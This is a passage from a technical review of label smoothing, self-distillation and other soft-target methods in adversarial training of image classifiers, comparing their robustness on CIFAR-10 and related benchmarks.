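| SVHN | +3.24 | +6.81 | −1.09 | +1.59 |
| STL-10 | −1.07 | +1.63 | +0.83 | +2.90 |

Ordinary smoothing helped in four of the eight comparisons and hurt in the other four. "No consistent improvement" would describe this better than "failure", and the gain on SVHN with PGD training is too large to ignore.

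The SVHN result is also the one most affected by the choice of attack. Under PGD, ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 52.88% to 66.20%, a gain of 13.3 points. Under A³ the gain was 3.2 points, so three quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared. DPLS shows the same pattern, gaining 23.7 points under PGD and 6.8 under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking. They tried to reduce it on SVHN by using the softened labels only for the weight update, and they attribute what remains to the combination of this dataset with PGD training.

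The hard-label network was a weak baseline. Its accuracy was 17.7 points lower under A³ than under PGD, compared with a 4.6-point drop on CIFAR-10, and TRADES with hard labels was 12.3 points more robust under A³. Removing the hardest tenth of the images, without smoothing, raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, more than ordinary smoothing did. Several different changes seem to help this network recover from a problem in its training. The 3.2 points may be a real gain in robustness, but they are weak evidence of how much smoothing would help a well-trained network.

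### Budgets above 8/255

Lee and colleagues' experiments stop at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Wu and colleagues trained all their networks at 8/255, so their experiments could at most show what happens when only the test budget grows. Judging label smoothing at 16/255 would require extrapolating or turning to methods that change the labels along with the budget.

Minhao Cheng and colleagues proposed such a method, customized adversarial training (CAT), in 2020. It gives every training image its own budget, which grows as long as the network withstands the attack, and smooths the label in proportion to that budget. The added probability comes from a random distribution over the classes that is uniform on average. CAT therefore gives the softest labels to the images that the network defends easily, whereas DPLS leaves easy images almost unsmoothed. The two methods aren't strictly in conflict,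 because DPLS attacks all images with the same budget.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed in the same year, ties the label to the size of the individual perturbation δ. The weight on the hard label is

$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

and the uniform distribution gets the rest, so α equals 1 − λ(δ). With ρ = 10, a perturbation that uses a tenth of the budget leaves 35% of the hard label, and one that uses half leaves 0.1%. At the full budget the target is uniform. The aim is for the network to become unsure as it moves away from real images, and to go on being unsure beyond the training budget, so that a confidence threshold can reject the attack.

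Rejecting perturbed images is different from classifying them correctly, which is what robust accuracy measures. If a network gives a uniform prediction for every perturbed image, it fails under AutoAttack, but a confidence threshold can correctly reject those images. Extreme smoothing at a large budget can therefore make sense when the system may decline to answer, but this doesn't show that smoothing helps a network that must choose a class. CAT and confidence-calibrated training don't isolate the effect of smoothing either, because CAT also changes the perturbation budgets and confidence-calibrated training also changes the intended output for perturbed images.

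Hard labels also have a problem at large perturbation budgets. Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues argued in 2022, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, that some perturbations at budgets such as 16/255 change what a person sees in the image, while others don't. When a perturbation does change what a person sees, the original hard label is wrong. Label smoothing moves some probability away from that label but spreads it evenly, so the class the image now shows gets no more of it than any other class.

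The mechanisms described so far point in different directions for larger budgets. Three of them matter here:

- **Attacks that favor particular classes.** If the probability an image loses goes mostly to one or two similar classes, a larger budget increases the error that a uniform target can't remove. This counts against smoothing.
- **Robust overfitting.** The late fall in robust accuracy became more severe as the budget rose to 8/255, and smoothing roughly halved that fall in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. If the trend continues, smoothing could be worth more at the final checkpoint of a long run at 12/255 or 16/255, and still add little with early stopping.
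- **Low confidence.** Smoothing acts most on images that the network already fits closely. A larger training budget leaves fewer perturbed images of that kind, so smoothing may simply have less to do, at least until the network starts to memorize.

Under the linear model of hard images, however, the ideal smoothing amounts may become more alike once the budget is so large that most images are hard. Using one α for all of them would then be a smaller mistake, but spreading the smoothing evenly over the wrong classes would be as crude as before.

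None of this predicts a collapse at a particular budget. Testing for one would require training networks at 16/255 with and without smoothing, several times each, and attacking their best and final checkpoints with AutoAttack at 16/255. Attacking networks trained at 8/255 with a budget of 16/255 would instead test whether any robustness that smoothing adds extends beyond the perturbations seen in training. In either experiment, both the smoothed and the hard-label networks will almost certainly be less accurate than at 8/255, so only the difference between them can show whether smoothing has failed.

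## Which other soft targets do better, and why?

Soft targets built from a network's predictions do better than uniform smoothing at the standard budget. On CIFAR-10, they raise peak AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.5 points over hard labels, whereas uniform smoothing typically adds less than one. Most of them also greatly reduce the accuracy lost late in training. These targets give more probability to the wrong classes that an image resembles, which may explain the gains. However, the same methods also soften some labels more than others, average over time or rely on a teacher network, and some methods that favor no wrong class also do well.

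### Self-guided label refinement

Yu and colleagues propose self-guided label refinement (SGLR) in place of uniform smoothing. SGLR computes the target for an image in three steps.

1. Average the network's current predictions for the clean image and its perturbed copy.
2. Blend the result into a running average of earlier predictions for that image, p̃.
3. Mix the running average with the hard label e:

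$$q=(1-r)\,e+r\,\tilde p$$

Suppose the running average for a picture of a cat is 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 deer. With r = 0.2, the target is 0.92 cat, 0.06 dog, 0.02 deer and zero for the other seven classes. Uniform smoothing with the same 0.92 on cat would give each of the nine other classes about 0.009.

The running average is essential to the method. The gradient on the logits is p − q, where p is the current prediction, and it splits into two parts:

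$$p-q=(1-r)(p-e)+r\,(p-\tilde p)$$

The first part is the hard-label gradient, slightly weakened. The second pulls the prediction toward earlier predictions. If the target used only the current prediction for the perturbed image, held fixed during the update, p̃ would equal p, the second part would vanish, and SGLR would be hard-label training with a smaller gradient. Its benefit must therefore come from the delay in the average or from including the clean image.

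Suppose the network starts to memorize the cat picture, and its confidence jumps from 0.6 to 0.95 while the running average is still 0.6. A hard label would push the "cat" logit up further, with a gradient of −0.05. SGLR's target is 0.92, so its gradient is 0.95 − 0.92 = +0.03, which pushes the logit down. Once the average catches up, the hard-label part of the target pushes the logit up again. SGLR thus slows the growth of confidence, whereas label smoothing sets a finite best logit gap.

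An experiment with wrong labels supports this account. Yu and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. With hard labels, training accuracy approached 100%, so the network had memorized the random labels. With SGLR, training accuracy did not exceed 60%, the share of images whose labels were unchanged.

SGLR needs no teacher, but unlike ordinary PGD training, it needs a prediction for the clean image. This takes one more forward pass, which adds little to the roughly eleven forward and backward passes of each weight update. Storing a running average for every CIFAR-10 training image takes only 500,000 numbers. Some details are uncertain because the final loss in the published pseudocode uses only the running average, while the equations also include the hard label.

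### Temporal ensembling and weight averaging

Temporal ensembling also uses a network's past predictions. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied it to adversarial training in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Wu and colleagues describe it as adding a consistency loss that discourages the network from changing its predictions over time. This resembles the second part of the SGLR gradient. Temporal ensembling requires stored predictions but no teacher.

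In 2021, Tianlong Chen and colleagues combined distillation with weight averaging in a method called KD-SWA. It uses two pretrained teachers, one trained normally and one adversarially, and averages the student's weights over the course of training. Yu and colleagues count four forward passes per training iteration for KD-SWA and two for SGLR, not including the computation needed to train the teachers. If the robust teacher is as large as the student, training it roughly doubles the total computation.

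Yu and colleagues compare these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18. They also include adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights during training instead of changing the labels.

| Method | Clean, best | Clean, final | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.7% | 82.4% | 50.7% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
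| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 82.8% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| SGLR | 82.9% | 83.0% | 56.4% | 55.9% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| KD-SWA | 84.7% | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| AWP | 82.1% | 81.1% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 50.6% | 49.9% |

Under AutoAttack, uniform smoothing scored 48.4% at the best checkpoint and 44.6% at the final one. SGLR scored 2.8 and 5.6 points higher, respectively. Its final checkpoint also scored 2.5 points higher than the best hard-label checkpoint, so training to the end with SGLR gave better robustness than early stopping with hard labels. SGLR beat temporal ensembling by only 0.6 points at both checkpoints, which is weak evidence that it is better, given the lack of repeated runs.

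AWP uses hard labels and matches temporal ensembling almost exactly under AutoAttack, so a gain of this size evidently doesn't require a better target.

PGD overstates the benefit of SGLR, as it does for uniform smoothing. SGLR adds 5.7 points at the best checkpoint under PGD-20 but 3.5 under AutoAttack. It also improved peak AutoAttack accuracy in other settings, from 22.7% to 27.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.2% to 54.3% with a larger network on CIFAR-10. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller, from 49.0% to 50.7%.

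### How much weight should the predictions get?

Yu and colleagues also varied r and a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature flattens the predictions that go into the target. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Temperature | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4% / 43.7% | 83.5% / 54.9% | 82.8% / 54.2% | 78.5% / 52.7% | 69.1% / 48.3% |
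| 1.5 | 83.2% / 45.7% | 82.9% / 55.9% | 83.1% / 53.2% | 80.6% / 50.4% | 74.5% / 49.8% |
| 2 | 82.9% / 45.8% | 84.4% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 52.0% | 78.5% / 50.9% | 75.6% / 47.8% |

Robust accuracy is highest at r = 0.2 for every temperature. At r = 0.8, clean accuracy is 7 to 13 points lower than at r = 0, probably because a network that learns mostly from its own predictions gets too little correction from the labels.

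The r = 0 column shows roughly how noisy the results are. The target there is the hard label, so the temperature should make no difference, yet robust accuracy ranges from 43.7% to 45.8%. If that spread is due to chance, the differences of one or two points between temperatures at r = 0.2 could be chance too. The gain of 8 to 11 points from r = 0 to r = 0.2 is too large for that. But the table's figures are probably PGD-20 accuracies late in training, since the highest one matches SGLR's final score in the main comparison, so they exaggerate the gain in peak robustness.

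SGLR also improved calibration on PGD examples. At the final checkpoint, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10, compared with 0.43 for hard labels. Under Square, the gradient-free attack, SGLR was better calibrated than hard labels at the final checkpoint (0.22 against 0.39) but worse at the best checkpoint (0.20 against 0.07). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is still not well calibrated.

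### Learning from a teacher

Annealed self-distillation, the method of Wu and colleagues, averages the network's weights instead of its predictions and uses the averaged network as a teacher. The target combines the teacher's prediction on the clean image, with weight λ, and the hard label, with weight 1 − λ. The temperature starts high because the teacher's early predictions contain little information about which classes resemble each other, and it falls as the teacher improves. λ rises during training, so the teacher's prediction makes up more of the target.

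The method adjusts λ for each image so that the annotated class has the highest probability in the target. If the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, the method reduces λ by that class's lead over the annotated one. Suppose the teacher gives the cat picture 0.5 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and 0.1 for "deer", and λ is 0.7. The lead is 0.1, so λ falls to 0.6, and the target becomes 0.64 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.06 for "deer".

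This method needs only a second set of weights and the teacher's prediction for each image, not a pretrained network. It uses the soft target in both the attack and the weight update, so, like label smoothing, it can misdirect the attack.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) use a fixed teacher in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, a revised version of the paper that proposed implicit label noise. They first train a robust network, the teacher, in the usual way. They then train a new network on a mixture of the hard labels and the teacher's predictions for the perturbed images. This requires a second full run of adversarial training.

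Earlier work had set the temperature to 2 and the teacher's weight to 0.5. Dong and colleagues instead chose the values that gave the highest average log-probability to the labels of perturbed images held out from training. On CIFAR-10, these were a temperature of 1.47 and a weight of 0.8.

Taken literally, the fitting rule has a trivial solution. A target made only of the hard label would predict that label perfectly, so the fitted weight would be zero. The actual procedure must therefore include something the formula omits. A second problem is that the held-out labels are copied from the clean images, and according to the label-noise theory, those labels are wrong for the perturbed images. The fit can measure how predictable the copied labels are, but not how annotators would label the perturbed images.

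Both groups trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD at 8/255. The table lists AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, followed by the final checkpoint. Each method has its own hard-label baseline.

| Dataset | Hard labels (Wu) | Annealed self-distillation | Hard labels (Dong) | Teacher, preset values | Teacher, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.81% / 43.19% | 50.38% / 47.18% | 47.35% / 41.42% | 48.76% / 46.33% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
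| CIFAR-100 | 24.95% / 19.66% | 26.87% / 24.23% | 24.79% / 19.75% | 25.77% / 23.58% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.06% / 15.86% | 19.46% / 18.83% | 17.20% / 15.40% | 17.86% / 17.18% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, annealed self-distillation and the fitted teacher raise peak accuracy by similar amounts, 1.57 and 1.70 points. At the final checkpoint, self-distillation gains 4.0 points and the fitted teacher gains 7.4. The gap may widen because an averaged teacher gradually absorbs what the student memorizes, while a fixed teacher doesn't change.

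Yu and colleagues list AutoAttack accuracies of 49.1% and 48.8% for distillation in their comparison. These match the fitted teacher's rounded results here, but the clean accuracies beside them match the results for the teacher with preset values. Yu and colleagues apparently took the figures from the earlier paper and mixed two rows. Their comparison is therefore useful for rough rankings, but some of its smaller differences may reflect different training runs and settings.

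### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest why informative targets might help. A cross-class feature is one that several classes share, such as wheels, which are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". Wheels distinguish both vehicles from a cat, even though they don't distinguish a car from a truck.

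Early in adversarial training, learning about wheels lowers the loss. Once the loss is low, the same feature adds to it under hard labels, because it raises the "truck" logit for pictures of cars. The network can lower its training loss further by relying on features that belong to only one class. On this account, it then loses evidence that would have helped it resist attacks on new images. A target that gives "truck" some probability for a picture of a car reduces the pressure to discard the wheel feature.

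To measure this, Wei and colleagues break each logit into the contributions of the features in the network's last hidden layer. They average these contributions over the perturbed test images of each class, which gives one vector A_i per class, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(0,\cos(A_i,A_j)\big)$$

Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so this score can range from 0 to 90. A higher score means the classes share more features. CIFAR-10 networks were trained with hard labels at three budgets.

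| Training budget | Score at epoch 10 | Score, best | Score, final | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The score rises until the best checkpoint and then falls along with robust accuracy. Wei and colleagues found a similar decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. Networks trained without attacks showed no comparable decline. With distillation, the score hardly differed between the best and final checkpoints.

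For one car, highlighted image regions showed that the best checkpoint relied on the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final checkpoint relied only on the roof. The final checkpoint misclassified the attacked image. Wei and colleagues caution that many learned features are harder to interpret.

Robust overfitting grew more severe up to 8/255, but in the table the late fall in accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 and 3.2 points at the larger budgets. As a share of peak accuracy, the fall stays between 10% and 12%. So there is little reason to expect soft targets to prevent a larger late fall at 16/255 than they do at 8/255.

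### What the theory of shared features assumes

A model with three classes shows how soft labels could preserve shared features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives the shared features a common weight, w₂. With regularization strength ρ, adversarial training sets this weight to

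$$w_2=\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mu-2\varepsilon-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

or to zero if the expression is negative. The weight on a class's own feature is (μ − 2ε)/ρ, so the classifier gives up the shared features first as the budget grows. With smoothing amount β in this model, the shared weight becomes

$$w_2=\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mu-(1-\beta)\Big(2\varepsilon+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)\Big)$$

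When μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, smoothing with β = 0.2 raises the shared weight from 0.32 to 0.45 at a budget of 0.2. It also raises the budget at which the weight reaches zero, from 0.36 to 0.48.

But Wei and colleagues model distillation with uniform smoothing, because the two wrong classes in their model are symmetrical and a teacher would treat them alike on average. Their theory therefore explains why soft labels might beat hard ones, but not why informative targets might beat uniform ones.

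The measurements also don't establish the cause. Shared features disappear as a network overfits, but overfitting could be causing their disappearance. If so, anything that prevents overfitting might keep the score high, including AWP, which doesn't alter the labels. A more informative test would compare the scores for distillation and uniform smoothing at the same confidence in the correct class.

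### Changing the amount of smoothing by class

The amount of smoothing can matter even when the wrong classes all get the same probability. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing amount of 0.2 for every class, spread over the nine wrong classes. They trained another with 0.05 for the difficult classes and 0.35 for the easy ones.

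Average accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%, but accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. A second architecture gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues explain that a sharper label gives a stronger training signal, so training focuses more on the classes that have one. The improvement might be smaller under AutoAttack, since the test used PGD.

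This can be reconciled with DPLS, which improved robustness by giving difficult images softer labels. DPLS weakens the influence of images that the network can only memorize, whichever class they belong to. Smoothing by class instead changes how strongly training favors one class over another, so it can redistribute accuracy between classes without raising the average.

Zhao and colleagues built a distillation method on this finding. After each pass through the data, it lowers the teacher's temperature for classes where the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. They compared it with RSLAD, the method it extends, using a larger robust teacher and evaluating with AutoAttack at 8/255.

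| Student and dataset | RSLAD, average | Class temperatures, average | RSLAD, worst | Class temperatures, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.25% | 50.25% | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 50.67% | 48.71% | 23.9% | 30.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.46% | 25.39% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

"Worst" means the least robust class on CIFAR-10 and the least robust tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100. The worst-class gains persist under AutoAttack, but average robustness falls by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

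### Moving probability to classes that don't exist

*Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, adds outputs to the network that correspond to no real class. These outputs, rather than the wrong classes, receive the probability that smoothing removes from the label.

With ten real classes, ten virtual ones and α = 0.2, the target for a cat is 0.8 for "cat", 0 for each of the other nine real classes and 0.02 for each virtual class. After training, the network drops the virtual outputs and applies softmax to the real ones only. The only overhead is a larger final layer.

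Virtual smoothing sets the target for every wrong real class to zero, as a hard label does. Unlike uniform smoothing, it therefore doesn't push the logits of those classes toward the same value or set a finite optimal gap between them and the correct logit. Only the gap between the correct logit and the virtual ones has a finite optimum, which is ln 40, or about 3.7, for these settings. Any regularization must therefore work through the features that the real and virtual outputs share.

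In ordinary training, virtual smoothing raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.43% to 78.05% on CIFAR-100. Uniform smoothing reached 94.99% and 77.56%. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best α for each method. They report that virtual smoothing also made adversarially trained networks more robust than hard or uniformly smoothed labels did.

If that result holds under strong attacks, it is evidence against the idea that a target must encode which wrong classes an image resembles. A virtual target contains no such information and only removes the penalty for giving the wrong classes different probabilities.

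### Does the unequal split cause the gains?

The methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Softens some labels more than others | Averages over time | Needs a trained teacher | Treats real wrong classes unequally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLR | By image | Predictions | No | Yes |
| Temporal ensembling | By image, through a penalty | Predictions | No | Yes |
| KD-SWA | By image | Weights | Two | Yes |
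| Annealed self-distillation | By image | Weights | No | Yes |
| Fitted teacher | By image | No | One | Yes |
| DPLS | By image | Error counts | No | No |
| Smoothing by class | By class | No | No | No |
| Virtual smoothing | No | No | No | No |

Every method that treats the wrong classes unequally also softens some images' labels more than others. DPLS varies the softening between images but treats the wrong classes equally. With PGD training at 8/255, it gained 2.2 points, more than annealed self-distillation or the fitted teacher gained at their peaks. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because DPLS used a larger network and a different attack, but they show that an equal split can produce a gain of similar size.

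SGLR has the highest peak accuracy in its comparison, yet it works best at r = 0.2, where its target contains little information about the wrong classes. In the cat example, only 0.08 of the probability goes to wrong classes. Dividing this 0.08 well seems unlikely to explain most of SGLR's 2.8-point lead over uniform smoothing. The pull toward past predictions is at least as plausible a cause, and temporal ensembling, which relies on a similar pull, does almost as well.

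Comparing the two versions of the fixed teacher also shows that a sensible ranking of the wrong classes isn't enough by itself. Changing the temperature and the teacher's weight leaves that ranking the same, but it changes the confidence in the correct class and how sharply the wrong classes differ. On CIFAR-10, using the fitted temperature and weight raised final accuracy by 2.5 points.

To isolate the split, an experiment would have to keep the probability of the correct class fixed for every image and change only the rest. None of the comparisons above does this. Suppose a teacher-based target for a cat is 0.60 cat, 0.28 dog and 0.12 deer. The experiment would train one network on each of these versions:

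- **Original:** 0.60 cat, 0.28 dog, 0.12 deer.
- **Flattened:** 0.60 cat and 0.044 for each of the other nine classes.
- **Shuffled:** 0.60 cat, with 0.28 and 0.12 assigned to two random wrong classes, such as truck and frog.

If the original beats the flattened version, the unequal split helps. If the shuffled version does as well as the original, the benefit comes from having a few large probabilities, whichever classes they fall on. The random assignment should stay the same throughout training, since drawing a new one in each pass would average out to the flattened target. A fourth network, trained with uniform smoothing at the same average confidence, would show how much of the benefit comes from varying the amount of smoothing by image.

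The test's sensitivity depends on the method. Flattening this target moves 0.31 of the probability between classes, while flattening the SGLR target for the earlier cat picture moves only 0.06. A fixed teacher with a large weight would therefore give the clearest result. Keeping the teacher fixed would also prevent the changed targets from affecting later ones.
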